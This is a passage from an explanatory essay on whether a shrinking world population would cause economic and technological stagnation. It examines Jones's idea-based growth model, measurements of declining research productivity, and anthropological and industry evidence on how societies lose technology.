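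Jones stresses the difference between a small population and a shrinking one. If the world's population fell from 10 billion to 1 billion at 1 percent a year and then held steady, research would continue at a tenth of today's pace. Income would still reach double its present level, but only after about 1,660 years, far later than with 10 billion people. This conclusion relies on Jones's assumption that everybody produces ideas in the course of ordinary work. In Romer's model, people choose between research and other jobs, and research only pays if enough customers buy the results, so a very small population might do none.

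### The planner's trap

A government that saw stagnation coming might try to raise the birth rate. Jones tested whether that would work by letting the people in his model choose how many children to have. They divide their time between working and raising children, and they value their own consumption and the number of their descendants. They don't consider that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone else, so they have too few children. Jones set the model's parameters so that people spend an eighth of their time raising children and the population falls by half a percent a year.

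He then compared this outcome with what an ideal planner would choose, one who maximizes the welfare of a whole family line and does count the ideas. If the planner takes over early enough, people end up spending 46 percent of their time on children, which includes educating them. The population eventually grows 1.16 percent a year and income per person 0.43 percent a year, and both keep growing forever. Jones calls this the Expanding Cosmos.

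If the planner takes over late, the best plan leads to the Empty Planet. To a planner, an extra child has value as a descendant and as a source of ideas. The child's value as a source of ideas depends on how much new ideas add to what people already know. As the population shrinks, fewer people add to a growing stock of ideas, so each year's addition becomes tiny in proportion. Eventually the planner has almost no reason to want more children than parents want, and lets the population keep shrinking.

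In Jones's calibration, the point of no return comes when productivity growth falls to about 0.1 percent a year. A planner who takes over when growth is still 1 percent, or even 0.25 percent, steers the economy to the Expanding Cosmos. A planner who takes over just past the threshold still wants a slightly growing population, but it grows too slowly to keep up as ideas get harder to find. The population later begins a permanent decline, after which income rises only another 31 percent before leveling off. By Jones's equations, an economy that starts with 1 percent productivity growth and a population falling by half a percent a year would cross the threshold after about 240 years, with 30 percent of its original population.

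In the model, a late planner could still restore growth by having people raise more children, but no longer considers it worth the time. The trap therefore depends on what the planner values. Jones's planner discounts the future at 1.1 percent a year, as the parents do, and that rate comes entirely from an individual's chance of dying in a given year. By his formulas, a planner with the parents' other preferences but a discount rate below about 0.98 percent would want a growing population at any stage, and there would be no trap. Longtermists would generally use a lower rate, but they could still be unable to persuade parents to have more children, a political and cultural problem that Jones's planner doesn't have.

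If people's enjoyment of extra consumption fades somewhat faster than in Jones's main case, and ideas matter only as much as he estimates, even a planner who acts early cannot reach the Expanding Cosmos. The ceiling on income is a more robust result than the trap, because it depends only on the idea equation and the falling population, not on people's preferences.

### More capital, land and city dwellers

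Jones's model leaves out machines, buildings and land, and a smaller population would have more of each per person. Sasaki and Hoshida showed in 2017 that if capital never wore out, this effect could in theory keep income growing forever, because each person would have more and more capital as the population fell. Jones replies that real capital loses 3 to 5 percent of its value a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent or less. A society therefore has to keep replacing its capital, and capital per person settles at a constant level, as in the textbook model of growth. Capital per person would keep rising only if the population shrank faster than buildings and machines decayed.

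A shrinking population saves on investment, because it doesn't have to equip a growing workforce with new machines and housing. Weil estimated that this saving lowers the annual population growth rate at which consumption is highest by about half a percentage point. Using South Korean survival rates, he also compared populations that had grown or shrunk at a constant rate long enough for their age structure to settle. Consumption per person is 7.5 percent lower in a population shrinking by 2 percent a year than in a constant one, or 14.5 percent lower after allowing for the greater needs of old people. He considers this loss significant but smaller than the anxiety about population decline would suggest.

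The transition to a shrinking population is harder on an economy than steady decline. When fertility first falls, a country has few children to support and not yet many old people, which temporarily boosts consumption. South Korea's working-age share rose from 46 to 64 percent between 1975 and 2000, which added 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in GDP per person. Between 2020 and 2050 it will fall from 67 to 43 percent and subtract 1.1 points a year. By 2050, the country will have 27.5 to 32.5 percent fewer workers relative to the needs of its population than in 2020. That drop is more than twice the difference in this ratio between a constant population and one that shrinks steadily by 2 percent a year.

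In *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, Weil (2026) combined these effects with government debt, natural resources and the speed of technological progress. He found that continued low fertility would probably lower American living standards, but only slightly and after a long adjustment. A return to replacement fertility would lower them for several decades, because the country would have to raise the extra children before they could work. These findings are consistent with Jones, whose newer model also shows only a small gap between constant and shrinking populations after 50 years. Weil also studied a single country, which can draw on the rest of the world's ideas. Someone who cares mainly about the next two generations could accept both results and decide that low fertility is a minor economic problem.

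Land and minerals don't wear out as machines do, but having more of them per person may not sustain growth. If people can't easily substitute land for labor, even unlimited land per person yields a limited income, and long-run growth comes from technology alone. Jones illustrates this with a Robinson Crusoe who has the whole Earth to himself but can do only so much with it. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) models two effects of a larger population, which has to share natural resources among more people but also invents more. With realistic numbers, a slightly larger population would probably raise income per person in the long run. This result concerns small changes in population, so it gives little guidance about a fall from billions to millions.

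Urbanization could delay the slowdown. Song and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that cities can keep growing while the total population falls. If city dwellers produce more than their share of ideas, research output could hold steady for a time, but the urban share cannot exceed 100 percent. If moving everyone to cities immediately doubled the average person's output of ideas, the income ceiling in the newer model with β = 3 would rise from 1.59 to 1.91 times today's level. With the population falling 1 percent a year, total research output would fall back to its old level after 70 years.

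Better education has a similar limit. Jones concludes that better training could make up for a falling number of people forever only if each generation got more from the same years of schooling than the one before. Economists have not found evidence that this happens.

### Does a shortage of workers speed up invention?

The most direct evidence against Jones's pessimism comes from countries whose birth rates fell. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared birth rates with later economic performance between 1950 and 2020. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26 percent more GDP per worker in 2020. Wages followed a similar pattern across local labor markets in the United States. Total GDP was no lower in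 places with fewer births, even though they had fewer people of working age.

Acemoglu and his colleagues attribute this to technology. When young workers are scarce, firms have more reason to invent and buy machines that replace them. Countries with lower birth rates had more patents in automation and computing and exported more high-tech goods. Their total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital don't explain, also grew faster. A birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people was associated with about 16 percent more productivity growth over 30 years.

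This is good evidence that an aging country need not become poorer, but weaker evidence about a shrinking world. The study compares countries and regions over a period when the world's population roughly tripled and global research expanded, so a country with few births could apply a growing stock of ideas from everywhere to its own labor shortage. Jones's ceiling is a limit on the size of that shared stock, which comparisons between countries can't measure. Acemoglu and his colleagues also used military and civilian deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young people from the effect of having fewer people overall, and found that the scarcity of young people drives their results. But if a population shrinks steadily for long enough, its age structure stabilizes. Its young people then stop becoming scarcer relative to everyone else, although their number keeps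 falling.

The economics blog Noahpinion raises a different objection: businesses invest in new tools because they expect to sell what the tools produce, and fewer people means fewer customers. It cites a 2004 study by Acemoglu and Linn, which found that faster population growth increased innovation in medicines. A shortage of workers, however, encourages businesses to invest in new tools, and the record since 1950 suggests that this effect has been stronger for individual countries, most of which can also sell abroad.

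### Poorer lives or fewer lives

In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, Kuruc (2024) accepts the idea equation but disputes that a smaller population makes anyone worse off. A smaller population makes discoveries more slowly, but fewer people live through each year of waiting. Suppose every birth has the same small chance of producing the person who will cure cancer. If the population is half as large, the cure takes twice as long, and the same number of people live and die without it.

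He makes this precise by measuring time in person-years, the total years lived by all people, instead of calendar years. If λ is 1 and a constant share of people do research, the level of technology depends only on the number of person-years lived so far. Technology at the trillionth person-year from now will be the same whether that point comes in one century or in five. A larger population then reaches that point sooner, but the quality of each life is the same.

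Seen this way, the people of the Empty Planet lose nothing. A population of 10 billion that shrinks by 1 percent a year will live one trillion person-years in total, as many as a constant population of 10 billion lives in a century. On average, those trillion person-years are equally prosperous in both worlds. After that, the shrinking population has nobody left, while the constant one lives on at ever higher incomes. The loss is the people who never exist, and some views of population ethics do not count that as a loss.

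Kuruc tested how well the result holds up when the model changes. If λ is below 1, as in Jones's preferred calibration, researchers duplicate less of each other's work when fewer people work at the same time, and individual lives in a smaller population are slightly better. If collaboration pushed λ above 1, a larger population would be better for individuals. Losing knowledge over time would also favor larger populations, because more people could benefit from each idea before it disappeared. Kuruc judges that plausible rates of loss would not outweigh the benefit of less duplication, but notes that economists have hardly studied how knowledge decays. Jones adds that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population would eventually fall instead of leveling off.

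The strongest reason that Kuruc leaves for preferring a larger population is that some dangers depend on the passage of time rather than on the number of people. If an asteroid is going to end humanity on a fixed date, a larger population will have lived more lives and made more discoveries by then. In his model, reaching the same lives and discoveries more slowly does no harm if humanity's time is unlimited, but it does if each passing year carries its own risk.

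## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Jones took his value for β, the exponent that sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, from measurements he made with three other economists. Much of the case for stagnation therefore depends on how good those measurements are.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing a technology's yearly growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers once improved a product by 2 percent a year and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

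Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Unlike a headcount of researchers, this measure includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers if employers pay them less.

### Chips, crops, medicines and the whole economy

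An earlier version under the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives figures for each case. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, 35 percent a year, held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort of the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The fall depends on whose research is counted. It is 8-fold on the most cautious measure and about 350-fold for Intel alone, which did a tiny share of the industry's research in 1971.

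Farm yields follow a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on better corn and soybean seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. The results are weaker if research on herbicides and pesticides is also counted, and research productivity then rises for cotton.

In medicine, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend after 1970, although drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it then partly recovered, and by 2014 the decline was fivefold. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. The results depend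 on how effort is measured. When all cancer publications are counted instead of only trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold | 10 | 0.2 |
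| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold | 11 | 4.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 11-fold | Down 4-fold | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold | Rising | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold | 20 | None given |
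| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold | 10 | None given |
| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | Up 4-fold | Down 9-fold | 6 | 1.1 |

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the growth of total factor productivity and input as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. Most of the 41-fold decline in research productivity comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

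Research productivity has fallen both within narrow fields, such as chips, crops and medicines, and across the national economy. The decline within fields counts against some economists' argument that the national figures mislead because a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product, and what each achieves, might be constant. The national decline counts against the possibility that entirely new product lines keep the economy going while progress stalls within each existing line, since research productivity for the whole economy should then have held steady.

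The data on firms are the weakest. Bloom and colleagues treated growth in a listed company's sales, stock market value or employment as a sign of new ideas, and kept only decades in which the company grew. Young companies often join the stock market while they are expanding quickly and slow down later, which could look like falling research productivity even if their scientists were as inventive as ever. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers these results alongside other studies and reaches much the same conclusion as Bloom and colleagues, that in varied fields each improvement has taken more and more research effort.

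### How the results give a β of 2 to 3

In the idea equation, technology grows at a steady rate only if rising research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty. That gives a simple formula:

β = λ × (growth rate of research effort) / (growth rate of technology)

In the United States, research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year and technology by about 1.5 percent. These rates give a β of 2.9 if λ = 1 and 2.2 if λ = 0.75, which Jones rounds to 3 and 2. Bloom and colleagues report 3.4 because they also count the slowdown in growth as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) uses 4.2 percent for research and 1.61 percent for technology, which imply a β of about 2.6.

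The same reasoning explains why chips have a low β even though their research productivity fell quickly. Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so β is about 7/35, or 0.2. Strong demand for better chips led the industry to expand its research enormously, and it made a great deal of progress for the effort.

The table below shows how much the exact value matters by applying Jones's formulas to four values from this literature, with λ = 1 and initial income growth of 1 percent a year. The two lowest values come from single sectors or firms, so they only illustrate what a more favorable world would look like.

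| β | Income ceiling if the population shrinks 1% a year | Income after 1,000 years with a constant population |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 (whole economy) | 1.5 times today's | 2.8 times today's |
| 2.6 (Fernald and Jones) | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.1 (listed firms) | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 (chips) | 2.5 | 243 |

If the population keeps shrinking, income levels off at between 1.5 and 2.5 times today's level whichever value of β is right. If the population stays constant, β makes an enormous difference to income. Evidence that ideas are not getting much harder to find would therefore greatly improve the outlook for a civilization only if its population stabilized.

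### Is constant percentage growth a fair test?

By this definition, ideas get harder to find whenever a fixed number of researchers can't keep up the same percentage growth. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, notes that the dispute over the work of Bloom and colleagues centers on the choice of yardstick. In a short *Should-Read* comment, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, asks of constant percentage growth, "why should that be the benchmark?" A plant breeder who adds two bushels per acre every year is arguably as productive as ever, although two bushels is a smaller percentage of the harvest each year.

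In the idea equation, a β of 1 means that constant research effort produces constant absolute gains. The gains grow over time if β is below 1 and shrink if it is above 1. Estimates for the whole economy are well above 1, so each year of constant research would add less than the year before, even in absolute terms. The medical results also hold in absolute terms, because Bloom and colleagues measured drugs by the number approved and disease research by years of life saved. The choice between percentage and absolute gains matters much more for listed firms, whose β of 1.1 implies nearly constant absolute gains. Chips improved faster than constant absolute gains would require.

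### Growth from one-off gains

Research effort has grown quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023). Population growth is the only lasting source of growth in semi-endogenous models, but *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) attributes only around 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to it.

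More than 80 percent of the growth came from three other changes. People spent more years in school, a larger share of the world's workers did research, and the economy wasted less talent and capital, in part because employers and universities shut out fewer women and Black Americans. Fernald and Jones had earlier attributed more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to schooling and the rising share of researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a comment in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, interprets Jones's accounts to mean that such temporary gains produced 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth.

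All three changes have limits. Nobody can spend a whole life in school, the share of workers who do research cannot exceed 100 percent, and a barrier to talent can be removed only once. When these gains run out, growth depends on population growth alone, and that source also disappears after the population peaks. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* estimates that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises income by 0.38 percent, close to the one third in Jones's model.

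Growth would then slow as it does in Jones's model with a constant population, from 1 percent a year to half a percent in 33 years. A country's growth could slow this way before its population had fallen at all, so past growth of 2 percent a year is a poor guide to future growth in a tool-only civilization.

Jones also points to untapped talent as a force in the other direction. China and India have only recently begun to train scientists on a large scale, and many societies still discourage women from becoming inventors. Finding these people, whom he calls "new Einsteins", could keep the number of researchers growing fast for another few decades. This would also be a one-off gain, though a large one, and it would permanently raise the level of technology even after growth slowed again.

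### Three explanations for the decline

The falling numbers do not reveal why research has become less productive, and whether the decline is permanent depends on the cause.

On one view, new ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A new heart medicine, for example, has to improve on cheap medicines that already work well, so each success makes the next one harder. If this is the main cause of the slowdown, no reform can restore the old rate of progress, although a new field may offer easy discoveries again. The difficulty depends on what people have already discovered, so it would not ease if the population shrank.

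The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that researchers face a growing "burden of knowledge". Everyone is born knowing nothing, and the frontier of each field moves further away, so researchers must study longer or specialize more narrowly. He found that inventors obtained their first patents at later ages and worked in larger teams than earlier generations. In a separate study, he found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. People can lighten this burden. A good theory replaces many separate facts, better teaching shortens training, and longer healthy lives leave more years for research. A shrinking population would make the burden worse in one respect, because narrow specialization takes many people, and fifty researchers can't cover a field that needs a hundred kinds of expert.

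Others blame the way societies organize science. They argue that scientists chase citations and safe grants, and that companies may do research mainly to defend their market position, a possibility Bloom and colleagues also raise. Some evidence suggests that organization matters. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gave long-term support and tolerated early failure, with similar scientists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes scientists produced many more highly cited papers. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) found that in very large fields, new papers mostly cite work that is already famous, and few new ideas become central. A shrinking research community might therefore lose less progress than the drop in its numbers would suggest.

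Bad organization is the most hopeful explanation, since governments and universities could fix it within decades. It fits some of the record, including the partial recovery in drug research after 2007. But research productivity fell in chip making, plant breeding and medicine, which have different funders, customers and career systems, so a single institutional fault is unlikely to explain most of the decline. Probably all three causes contribute, and economists have no agreed way to measure their shares. Rapid growth in research effort may also explain part of the decline, because when many people join a field at once, they duplicate one another's work. This part would reverse as their numbers fell.

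### Have papers and patents become less original?

In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk measured how far 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents displaced earlier work. To calculate a paper's index, each later paper is scored +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites the paper and any of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores, so it runs from −1 to 1. If six of ten later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both, and one cites only the older work, the index is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3. Park and colleagues found that the average index for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, and that patents showed a similar decline from 1980.

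Critics then found a flaw in the data. A paper without references scores 1, because later papers cannot cite references it doesn't have. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) showed that databases often lack the reference lists of older papers, which makes early science look far more disruptive than it was, and that most of the decline disappears when these cases are removed. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with patents, because the data left out citations to patents from before 1976. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains after they adjust for missing references, and the matter is unsettled.

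Even if the original result holds, it does not mean that major discoveries are becoming rarer. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers rose sharply. A steady number of major discoveries from a much larger workforce is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that each discovery takes more effort. Given the doubts about the data, the disruption index adds little to the case for stagnation.

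### Do firms make worse use of ideas?

Bloom and colleagues mostly measure ideas by the growth that follows, so anything that prevents good ideas from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. Teresa Fort and colleagues tested this in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025) by linking patents to American firms over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, high-quality patenting showed little general decline, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patents, however, declined. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020) had found a possible reason. Since the 1980s, American firms that become more productive have expanded less than such firms used to, so good methods spread through less of the economy.

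This seriously challenges the recent national figures, although patents are an imperfect count of ideas and firms may now patent things they once would not have. It doesn't explain the longer decline, though. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the whole economy fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold after the 1980s. Sluggish markets also don't explain why doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes so many more engineers than it used to.

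If Fort and colleagues are right about recent decades, some of the slowdown stems from competition and business policy, which a tool-only civilization could improve. Doing so would again raise income only once, by moving workers and capital to the best firms.

### Plateaus in single technologies

Technologies often improve slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Engineers escape many plateaus by switching to a different technology, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and jets replaced propellers. An optimist can therefore argue that a plateau in one technology is not evidence that technology as a whole is reaching one.

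This has been true so far, but it has taken more and more researchers. New technologies from antibiotics to the internet arrived throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, and the national research productivity figures already include their effects. Computing raised research productivity slightly in the 1990s, but it then fell again. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on entirely new product lines might be as productive as ever if all the extra researchers went into refining existing products. They think this unlikely, because a growing population should bring more researchers to both.

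These measurements don't show how far technology could eventually go. In Jones's model with a constant population, growth fades but technology never reaches a ceiling. Showing a final limit would take a different kind of evidence, such as a physical law. Some technologies do have physical limits, since thermodynamics caps the efficiency of heat engines and transistors can't shrink indefinitely because they are made of atoms. No one has calculated such a limit for technology as a whole, and slow growth is weak evidence of one. Income per person barely grew for thousands of years before 1800, even though most of what people now know was still undiscovered.

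## Whether a smaller population can keep the technology it has

In Jones's idea equation, people add to the stock of ideas and never lose any, so even a vanishing population keeps everything it has learned. Real societies sometimes lose knowledge. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 observation that Tasmanian technology had declined over thousands of years and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island had died out completely. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, but that is less reassuring if the world's population is shrinking.

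The faster a society forgets technology, the more people it needs to maintain it. Suppose 10 billion people improve technology by 1 percent a year after losses, while society forgets a fraction *d* of it each year. New ideas must then add 1 percent plus *d* a year. If research output is proportional to population (λ = 1), the smallest population that can maintain today's technology is 10 billion × *d*/(1% + *d*).

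| Technology forgotten per year | Population that just holds today's level | Years to fall to that size from 10 billion, at 1.6 children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 billion | 75 |
| 0.1% | 900 million | 265 |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 510 |

Below that size, technology would decline, though slowly. At a loss of 0.1 percent a year, the level of technology would take about 700 years to halve even if all research stopped. Most of the evidence on such losses comes from anthropology.

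### How a small group loses a skill

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, its roughly 4,000 people had some 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills because too few people were left to learn from. At one site, Rocky Cape, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also vanish from the record about 3,800 years ago, although some archaeologists think those bones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

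Henrich's model explains how a group can lose a skill that everyone wants to keep. In each generation, all learners try to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount *a*. Copies also vary, with a spread *b*, because of luck, mistakes and experiments, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied. The best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. On Henrich's assumptions about how copies vary, the average skill changes in each generation by:

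−*a* + *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners who can observe one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. The skill improves if *N* is above e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577) and decays if it is below.

For a difficult skill with *a* = 8*b*, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. A pool of 4,000 gets better at it by 0.87*b* per generation, while a pool of 800, Henrich's estimate for Tasmania, gets worse by 0.74*b*. For a simple skill with *a* = 6*b*, the threshold is only about 230, so the same 800 people keep improving. The model can explain why Tasmania's bone tools disappeared while its stone tools got better. Because the rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, each tenfold fall in that number lowers the rate by 2.3*b* per generation, whatever the starting size. A society loses only the skills whose rate falls below zero.

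Critics of this view had proposed that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because the climate made other choices more sensible. Henrich compared the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed harpoons and sewn bark canoes. Their population was at least twice as large, and they kept contact with bigger groups to the north.

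### Do larger groups keep more technology?

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact and found that islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Islands suit the question because researchers can judge how much contact each had with others, which earlier studies of continental peoples had not recorded. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people. Kline and Boyd also counted working parts. According to a column by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off the reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as 16. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same link between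 population and tools among 40 farming and herding groups.

Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and his colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students drew an arrowhead or a fishing net in a computer game over 15 rounds, and larger groups developed more effective designs. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalyzed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the answer depends on the level of analysis, since a group's best design can improve with size even if its average member does no better.

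In two other experiments, people learned more when they could observe several predecessors. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, describes one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in which learners who watched five people tie complex knots did much better over the generations than those who watched one. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found that people solved more of a jigsaw puzzle over time if they saw three half-finished puzzles instead of one. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found that the flight distance of paper planes improved only when each person had a single predecessor. Learning from several people may have overloaded memory. All these groups were tiny, so the experiments test whether a few more teachers help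 and are weak evidence about a fall from billions to millions.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the broadest attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have given up are bone points, which people made by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make, though Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts that women had to tow while swimming. Vaesen and colleagues also questioned whether learners seek out the best practitioner. In small societies, children mostly learn from their parents, and if everyone learns only from their parents, the model no longer links population to skill. Henrich had shown that the threshold stays the same if learners copy their parents some of the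 time and the best practitioner the rest.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against a rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Six found no effect of population size on toolkits. The two that found an effect covered food-producing societies, and neither accounted for specialization, which tends to increase with population and can by itself enrich a society's toolkit.

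Archaeologists disagree even about what Tasmania's people lost, so Tasmania is a weak basis for predictions about industrial societies. Evidence from food producers is better, because modern economies resemble them more closely than they resemble hunter-gatherers, in both size and division of labor. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) describes the effect of population size as highly debated, but notes suggestions that it may matter more for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

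### Writing, trade and specialists

In Henrich's model, each generation copies the last, so errors build up. Learners with a good written record of the original may still fall short of it, but their children start again from the same standard. Digital storage makes such records almost free to copy, although disks and tapes wear out and somebody has to move the data to new ones.

Records preserve only what people thought to write down. In the 2000s, American engineers tried to resume production of Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material that factories had last made around 1989. The records were incomplete and most of the staff had retired. It took years to make the material again, partly because the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important. The engineers succeeded, so an industrial society can recover a lost technique if it still has skilled people and money.

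Trade enlarges the pool of people who learn from one another. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) found in a computer experiment that groups produced the most complex artifacts when information was easy to acquire and the population was large and only partly connected. Trade therefore helps much more when one country's population shrinks than when the world's does.

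Specialization makes modern societies more vulnerable to losing technology than their size suggests, because keeping a skill depends on how many people practice it. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza, 2023) modeled a population of 1,000 with and without ten separate guilds, each with its own tools. The guilds raised the total from about 2,850 tools to 3,540. When the population fell to 200, the society without guilds kept about 850 tools, or 30 percent, while the specialized one kept about 170, or 5 percent, since each guild now had only 20 members.

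These numbers are illustrative, and the model makes two harsh assumptions, that the population drops by 80 percent at once and that the ten guilds never merge. A world that took 250 years to shrink tenfold could combine related trades and train more people for the essential ones. Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest that the Norse settlement in Greenland, which had a few thousand people at its height, may have been too small to support its specialists after it lost contact with other Norse communities.

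### When there are too few customers

A society can also lose a technology it still understands if too few people buy it. Some of a factory's costs are the same however much it makes, so halving the number of units sold doubles those costs per unit. An advanced chip plant costs roughly $20 billion today, or 0.02 percent of a yearly world output of $100 trillion. With a hundredth of the population and the same income per person, the same plant would take 2 percent of output. That economy could afford one such plant, but not hundreds of projects of that size.

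Medicines have the same problem. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100,000 and testing a new drug costs $1 billion. The table shows the cost per patient as the world's population shrinks, and the number of people in an occupation that employs one person in 100,000.

| World population | Years from 10 billion, at 1.6 children per woman | Workers in the occupation | Testing cost per patient |
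|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0 | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 billion | 250 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 million | 500 | 1,000 | $1 million |
| 10 million | 750 | 100 | $10 million |

In a smaller population, a large clinical trial might not find enough patients. Training has fixed costs, since a medical school needs teachers and equipment whether it has ten students or a thousand.

Japan's working-age population has fallen by about 17 percent since 1995. Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *How an Economy Shrinks in Space*, tracked which industries remained in 448 of its urban areas. Each industry needs a minimum local population, which is about 30,000 for bakeries and internists, 50,000 for lawyers, more than a million for television production and more than 10 million for cardiovascular surgery. Between 2009 and 2021, the smallest cities lost 21 percent of their industries, and the largest lost almost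 none. Cities lost their rarest industries first. Across all cities, 42 percent of the most specialized fifth disappeared, against 0.3 percent of the most common fifth. In each period studied, 71 to 80 percent of the lost industries were still missing at the next census. Ogawa and Mori conclude that wage subsidies cannot bring back an industry whose market has become too small.

Yet all 494 industries with comparable data were still present somewhere in Japan in 2021. Industries that left small cities survived in larger ones, above all Tokyo, and patients can travel to a surgeon there. This is reassuring about mild national decline, but Japan's population had fallen by only about 2 percent by then, and the country trades with the whole world. Broad industry categories can also hide the loss of particular products. Population is only one cause of the losses in small cities, which began long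 before the nation started to shrink, partly because factories closed and fast trains arrived. If the world's population shrinks, an industry that already needs every customer on Earth will have no larger market to move to.

### How small an industrial society could be

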